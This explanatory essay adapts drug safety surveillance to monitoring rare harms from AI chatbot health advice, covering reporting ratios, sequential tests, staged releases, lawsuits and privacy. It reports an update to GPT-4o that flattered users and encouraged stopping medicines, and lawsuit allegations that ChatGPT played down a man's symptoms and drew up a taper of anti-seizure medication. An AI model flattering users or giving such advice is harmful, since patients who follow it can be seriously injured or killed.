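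Average harm can't be infinite, because severity has a limit. An answer can't kill more people than exist, and it usually affects only the person who asked. If α is 1.1 and no case can count for more than 10,000, the average is about 7. But estimating that average with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 18,000 harmful cases, and someone would have to find out what happened to the people in each one.

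Counting catastrophic errors avoids this problem because a single extreme case adds only one to the count. But an answer that could kill one person then counts the same as one that could kill dozens. To account for the difference, a developer would have to find out which users, such as nurses, pharmacists and people who write guidelines, pass the advice on to many others, and test those users' questions separately.

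## Finding harm after release

Even a careful developer may release a model with rare dangers that no test covered. Drug regulators face the same problem. *Correlation versus Causation* explains that companies win approval for new drugs with studies of at most 3,000 to 6,000 patients, which are too small to detect a reaction that affects about 1 patient in 10,000.

Many drugs are approved on less evidence than that. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken the drug before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for rare-disease medicines. By the rule of three, seeing no cases of a particular reaction in 1,787 patients rules out only rates above about 1 in 600. A reaction that occurs in 1 patient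 in 10,000 would have had a 16% chance of appearing at least once in a group that size.

Regulators approve such drugs because patients need them, and then keep watching. Of the 498 medicines, 82% came with plans for extra safety monitoring.

### A drug that passed its trials

The diabetes drug troglitazone went on sale in the United States in March 1997. About 2,500 people had taken it in trials, and none had suffered liver failure. Reports of liver failure began within months. The drug left the British market that December but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. By then, nearly 2 million Americans had taken it.

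Estimates of how often troglitazone caused liver failure vary widely. If the rate was 1 in 10,000, the trials had a 22% chance of including a case, while there would have been about 200 cases among 2 million users. The trials did contain near misses, since about 2% of patients on the drug had raised liver enzymes, compared with 0.6% on placebo. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Organotypic and Microphysiological Liver Models* counts 14 drugs that were withdrawn from the American and European markets over 30 years because of liver damage.

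### Reports, ratios and health records

The first warning that a drug is harmful usually comes from spontaneous reports, in which a doctor or patient tells the regulator that someone fell ill after taking it. When the illness is rare and distinctive, a handful of reports can be enough for regulators to act. European regulators suspended daclizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, after 12 cases of serious brain inflammation, three of them fatal, according to *Strategies for Early Prediction and Timely Recognition of Drug-Induced Liver Injury*. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that anecdotal reports were the supporting evidence for 72% of the withdrawals.

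Common illnesses are harder to link to a drug, because some patients would have had them anyway. Regulators therefore use disproportionality analysis to check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's side-effect reports, compared with reports for other drugs.

| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

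The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(20 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

The ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. If a television programme tripled the liver reports from 20 to 60, the ratio would rise from 4 to 11.5 with no change in the drug's effects. A thousand extra reports of a mild rash would instead lower the ratio from 4 to 2.

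A very dangerous drug can produce few reports if few people take it, so researchers need to know how many people took a drug to measure its risk. Active surveillance finds those people in health records and counts how many fell ill. *Severe Acute Liver Injury After Hepatotoxic Medication Initiation in Real-World Data* did this for 7.9 million people who started any of 194 suspect drugs. Seventeen drugs had at least five severe liver injuries per 10,000 patient-years, and 11 of those were not in the top danger category based on published case reports.

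### Why AI advice is harder to trace

*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug surveillance as a model for monitoring AI systems in use, partly because it is designed to find a few severe events among many minor ones. For AI advice, the table could list model versions instead of drugs, and injuries instead of reactions. But AI advice lacks several things that make drug surveillance work.

Unlike a prescription, a chatbot's advice normally leaves no record in the patient's file. The harm also happens after the conversation ends, so the company may not be able to tell a user who died from a satisfied user who closed the window.

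Even survivors may not suspect the advice. If a woman takes methotrexate daily because a chatbot told her to, her bone marrow may later fail. Her doctor may correctly report a reaction to methotrexate without ever learning about the chatbot.

Suppose ChatGPT makes one catastrophic error per million health answers, or about 14,600 a year at the volume assumed earlier. If one error in ten injures someone, that is 1,460 injuries a year. If one injured person in five suspects the chatbot, and one in 20 of those reports it, there would be about 15 reports. The reports would probably concern many different drugs and illnesses, so few would look alike.

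Nobody outside the company could turn those 15 reports into a rate, because only the company knows how many similar answers it gave. It could publish how many answers about methotrexate each model version gave without revealing any conversations. This would be one of the easiest improvements to make, although the share of injuries that people report would still be uncertain.

### What one case can prove

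A case report with the conversation attached can prove that a model gave a dangerous answer at least once, but not how often that happens. It also doesn't prove that the answer caused the injury, since the person may not have followed it or may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

At this scale, many people will by coincidence die soon after consulting a chatbot. If the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week had a death rate of 0.5% a year, about 29,000 of them would die within a week of asking, even if every answer were perfect. A list of such deaths is very weak evidence of harm unless the advice explains them.

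After a single report of harm, a company can estimate the risk per question by putting the same conversation to the same model 10,000 times and counting the dangerous answers. Drug regulators do not have this advantage, because giving a suspect drug to a patient again is dangerous. Repeating the conversation requires a preserved copy of the model and the full conversation, and the conversation was missing in the bromide case.

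When a patient has kept only a copied answer, patterns that developers can embed in a model's text might help identify where the answer came from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says researchers still need to work out how to make such tracing techniques part of routine monitoring and balance them with privacy.

### Where reports can go in 2026

Several public databases collect AI incidents. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), the AI Incident Database takes submissions from outsiders, while a monitor run by the OECD gathers news headlines. Both cover AI systems of every kind and consist mainly of events that made the news, so the number of entries reflects press coverage more than the error rate of any chatbot.

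Dai and colleagues propose that people report problems with one named system, and that whoever runs the scheme looks for patterns across the reports. They knew of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI. Social media has occasionally served this purpose informally. In April 2025 users complained that an update to GPT-4o flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines, and OpenAI reversed it about a week later. That fault affected a wide range of users and made for entertaining posts, which a wrong dosing interval for one drug would not.

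In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. A general chatbot usually falls outside these rules if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. Even among AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration, only 9% had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

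AI companies have much better data than any of these channels provide. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups conversations with Claude by subject to discover unexpected uses, and a company can sample conversations by risk. But these methods show what the model wrote and seldom show what happened after the conversation.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a system that would collect incident reports from both developers and users. It notes that some systems in other fields accept anonymous or confidential reports. *Beyond Training* draws a lesson from aviation, where investigators keep safety reporting separate from legal liability. Without that separation, an AI company that records an injury may be creating evidence against itself.

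### Lawsuits as evidence

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt others or kill themselves. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also mention poor tax advice. Florida had made the allegation about medical advice in June, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (EPIC, 2026). California filed its own suit over safety claims in November.

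According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. This reply mostly addresses the allegations about children. On medical advice, the company said in an earlier case that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

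The eight complaints should not count as eight independent findings. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages are identical. Eight states considered the allegations serious enough to sue over, but the complaints contain no estimate of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice.

Private lawsuits describe individual cases in more detail. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleged in July that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, as described in eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the chatbot first told Winters to see a physician. He alleges that in later conversations it dropped that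 advice, suggested specific drugs, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get help.

If this account is right, a rater who sampled the first answer would have given it a good score. The danger developed over several conversations, and raters who score one answer at a time do not see those conversations together.

In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Such a schedule can look careful and well organised to a rater who does not ask whether the patient should stop the drug at all.

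Both accounts come from the plaintiffs, but as the cases proceed, courts can order a company to hand over conversation logs, and each side has a strong incentive to find weaknesses in the other's account. A lawsuit may therefore establish what happened to one person far better than an incident database can. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs, because people are most likely to sue when the injury is grave, the conversation survives and a lawyer thinks they can win.

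### Linking advice to outcomes

The most direct way to measure harm would be to link conversations to health records. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes monitoring health outcomes as a long-term ideal, but identifies privacy and the fact that different organisations hold the data as obstacles.

Researchers could look for harm by comparing users whom the company had randomly assigned to two versions of a model. They would ask volunteers in both groups for access to their health records and look for a difference in injuries. Comparing people who ask a chatbot about chest pain with people who don't would be misleading, because those who ask have more heart attacks whatever the chatbot tells them.

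Suppose 1 volunteer in 10,000 suffers a particular serious injury with the old version, and the new version doubles that rate. The study would need about 235,000 volunteers per version, according to the formula for comparing two rates. A company with hundreds of millions of users could attempt a study that large.

Comparing all hospital stays between the two versions would take too many volunteers to be practical. If 1 volunteer in 1,000 went to hospital each month anyway, and the new version added 1 stay per 100,000 volunteers, a one-month study would need about 158 million volunteers per version. Researchers would instead have to look for specific injuries, such as bone marrow failure in people who take methotrexate, and could miss harms that nobody had thought to look for.

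### Repeated looks at the data

Reports arrive continuously, so a safety team will want to keep checking them. An ordinary test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the team looks at the data once. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, five evenly spaced looks at the growing data give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and 20 looks give about 25%. That chance approaches 100% as the looks continue.

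A sequential test uses a stricter line that remains valid however often anyone looks. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the model is within its safety limit. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. The stake shrinks slightly with every user who comes to no harm and grows with every serious event. If the model really is within the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and a result called Ville's inequality applies:

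P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the team stops the release when the stake reaches 20, so the chance of ever stopping a model that is within the limit is at most 5%.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) applied sequential tests to past reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after Covid-19 vaccination. They compared each group's share of the reports with its share of vaccinated people. Depending on the test and its settings, the method would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021.

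This result is impressive, but it relied on two things that AI advice lacks. The government had published vaccination counts by age group and sex, and doctors had already warned about myocarditis, so Dai and colleagues knew which reaction to test. The method also needs a limit on how far a group's tendency to report can differ from the average. For example, if a group makes up 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its tendency to report is at most 1.25 times the average, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

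### A staged release

A company can combine a sequential test with a staged release, in which a new model first goes to a small random group of users and reaches more people only if the results are good. Suppose the company sets a limit of 1 serious event per 100,000 users and designs its bets to detect a rate four times as high. Each event multiplies the stake by 4, and each user without one reduces it by 0.003%. After n users and k events:

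stake ≈ 4ᵏ × e^(−0.00003n)

| Users so far | Events expected at the limit | Events that stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 24 |

If the model seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, the third serious event will occur after about 3,000 users on average, and the company will stop the release. If reports take weeks to arrive, all 10,000 people in the first stage may use the model before anyone notices, and about ten will be seriously harmed. Releasing the same model to 40 million people at once could seriously harm 40,000.

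The rule is much worse at detecting small excesses. A rate twice the limit might never trigger it, because the bets are sized for a rate four times the limit. Dai and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the size of the bets as reports come in.

Having no reason to stop is also different from having shown that the model is safe. A confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that stays valid when the data are checked repeatedly, can be used for both decisions. The company stops if the whole interval is above the limit, and it can call the model safe if the whole interval is below. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, calling the model safe would take at least 300,000 users without an event, so the early stages have to proceed on weaker evidence.

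Staged releases can still limit how much harm comes next. If none of the first 10,000 users suffers a serious event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of such events. The next 100,000 users should therefore suffer at most about 30 on average. The figure is the same for every tenfold expansion after a stage with no serious events, because the bound is three divided by the number of users in that stage. Threefold expansions would reduce it to about nine.

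All of this assumes that the company learns of every event. If it hears about only one in ten, a model that harms 1 user in 1,000 will pass the first stage 92% of the time. If those reports arrive promptly, the rule would stop the model after about 33,000 users on average, when about 33 people had suffered a serious event. Early users also have to resemble later ones, which is a concern in the Utah pilot too. Some injuries take longer to appear than a company is willing to wait.

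The main moral objection to staged release is that the company learns from people who have already been harmed. Participants in a drug trial agree to the risk, while users whose chatbot changes overnight may not know they are in the first stage. This is a strong reason to tell users and to run all the safer tests first. It does little to justify releasing the model to everyone at once, which would expose more people and give no early warning. If reviewers read conversations as the release proceeds, the company can also stop when they find dangerous answers, without waiting for an injury.

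### The cost of reading conversations

Reading conversations to find harm can also make users less candid. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September, alleging that strangers at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. People ask chatbots about abortions, addictions and crimes. If they expect a stranger to read the conversation, some will leave out the most important facts, such as a medicine they take or an arrest, and will get worse advice.

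Some of these methods intrude on privacy much more than others. A user who reports an injury can choose to attach the conversation, and publishing the number of answers on each subject exposes nobody. Random review is more intrusive. Linking conversations to medical records is the most intrusive and is hard to justify without explicit consent.

A company could reasonably start with voluntary reports and published counts, and read only as many random conversations as its estimate requires. The company could remove names before reviewers see them, though a detailed medical history can still identify someone. Avoiding human review would protect privacy better, but the company would then depend on model raters to detect the errors they are most likely to miss.
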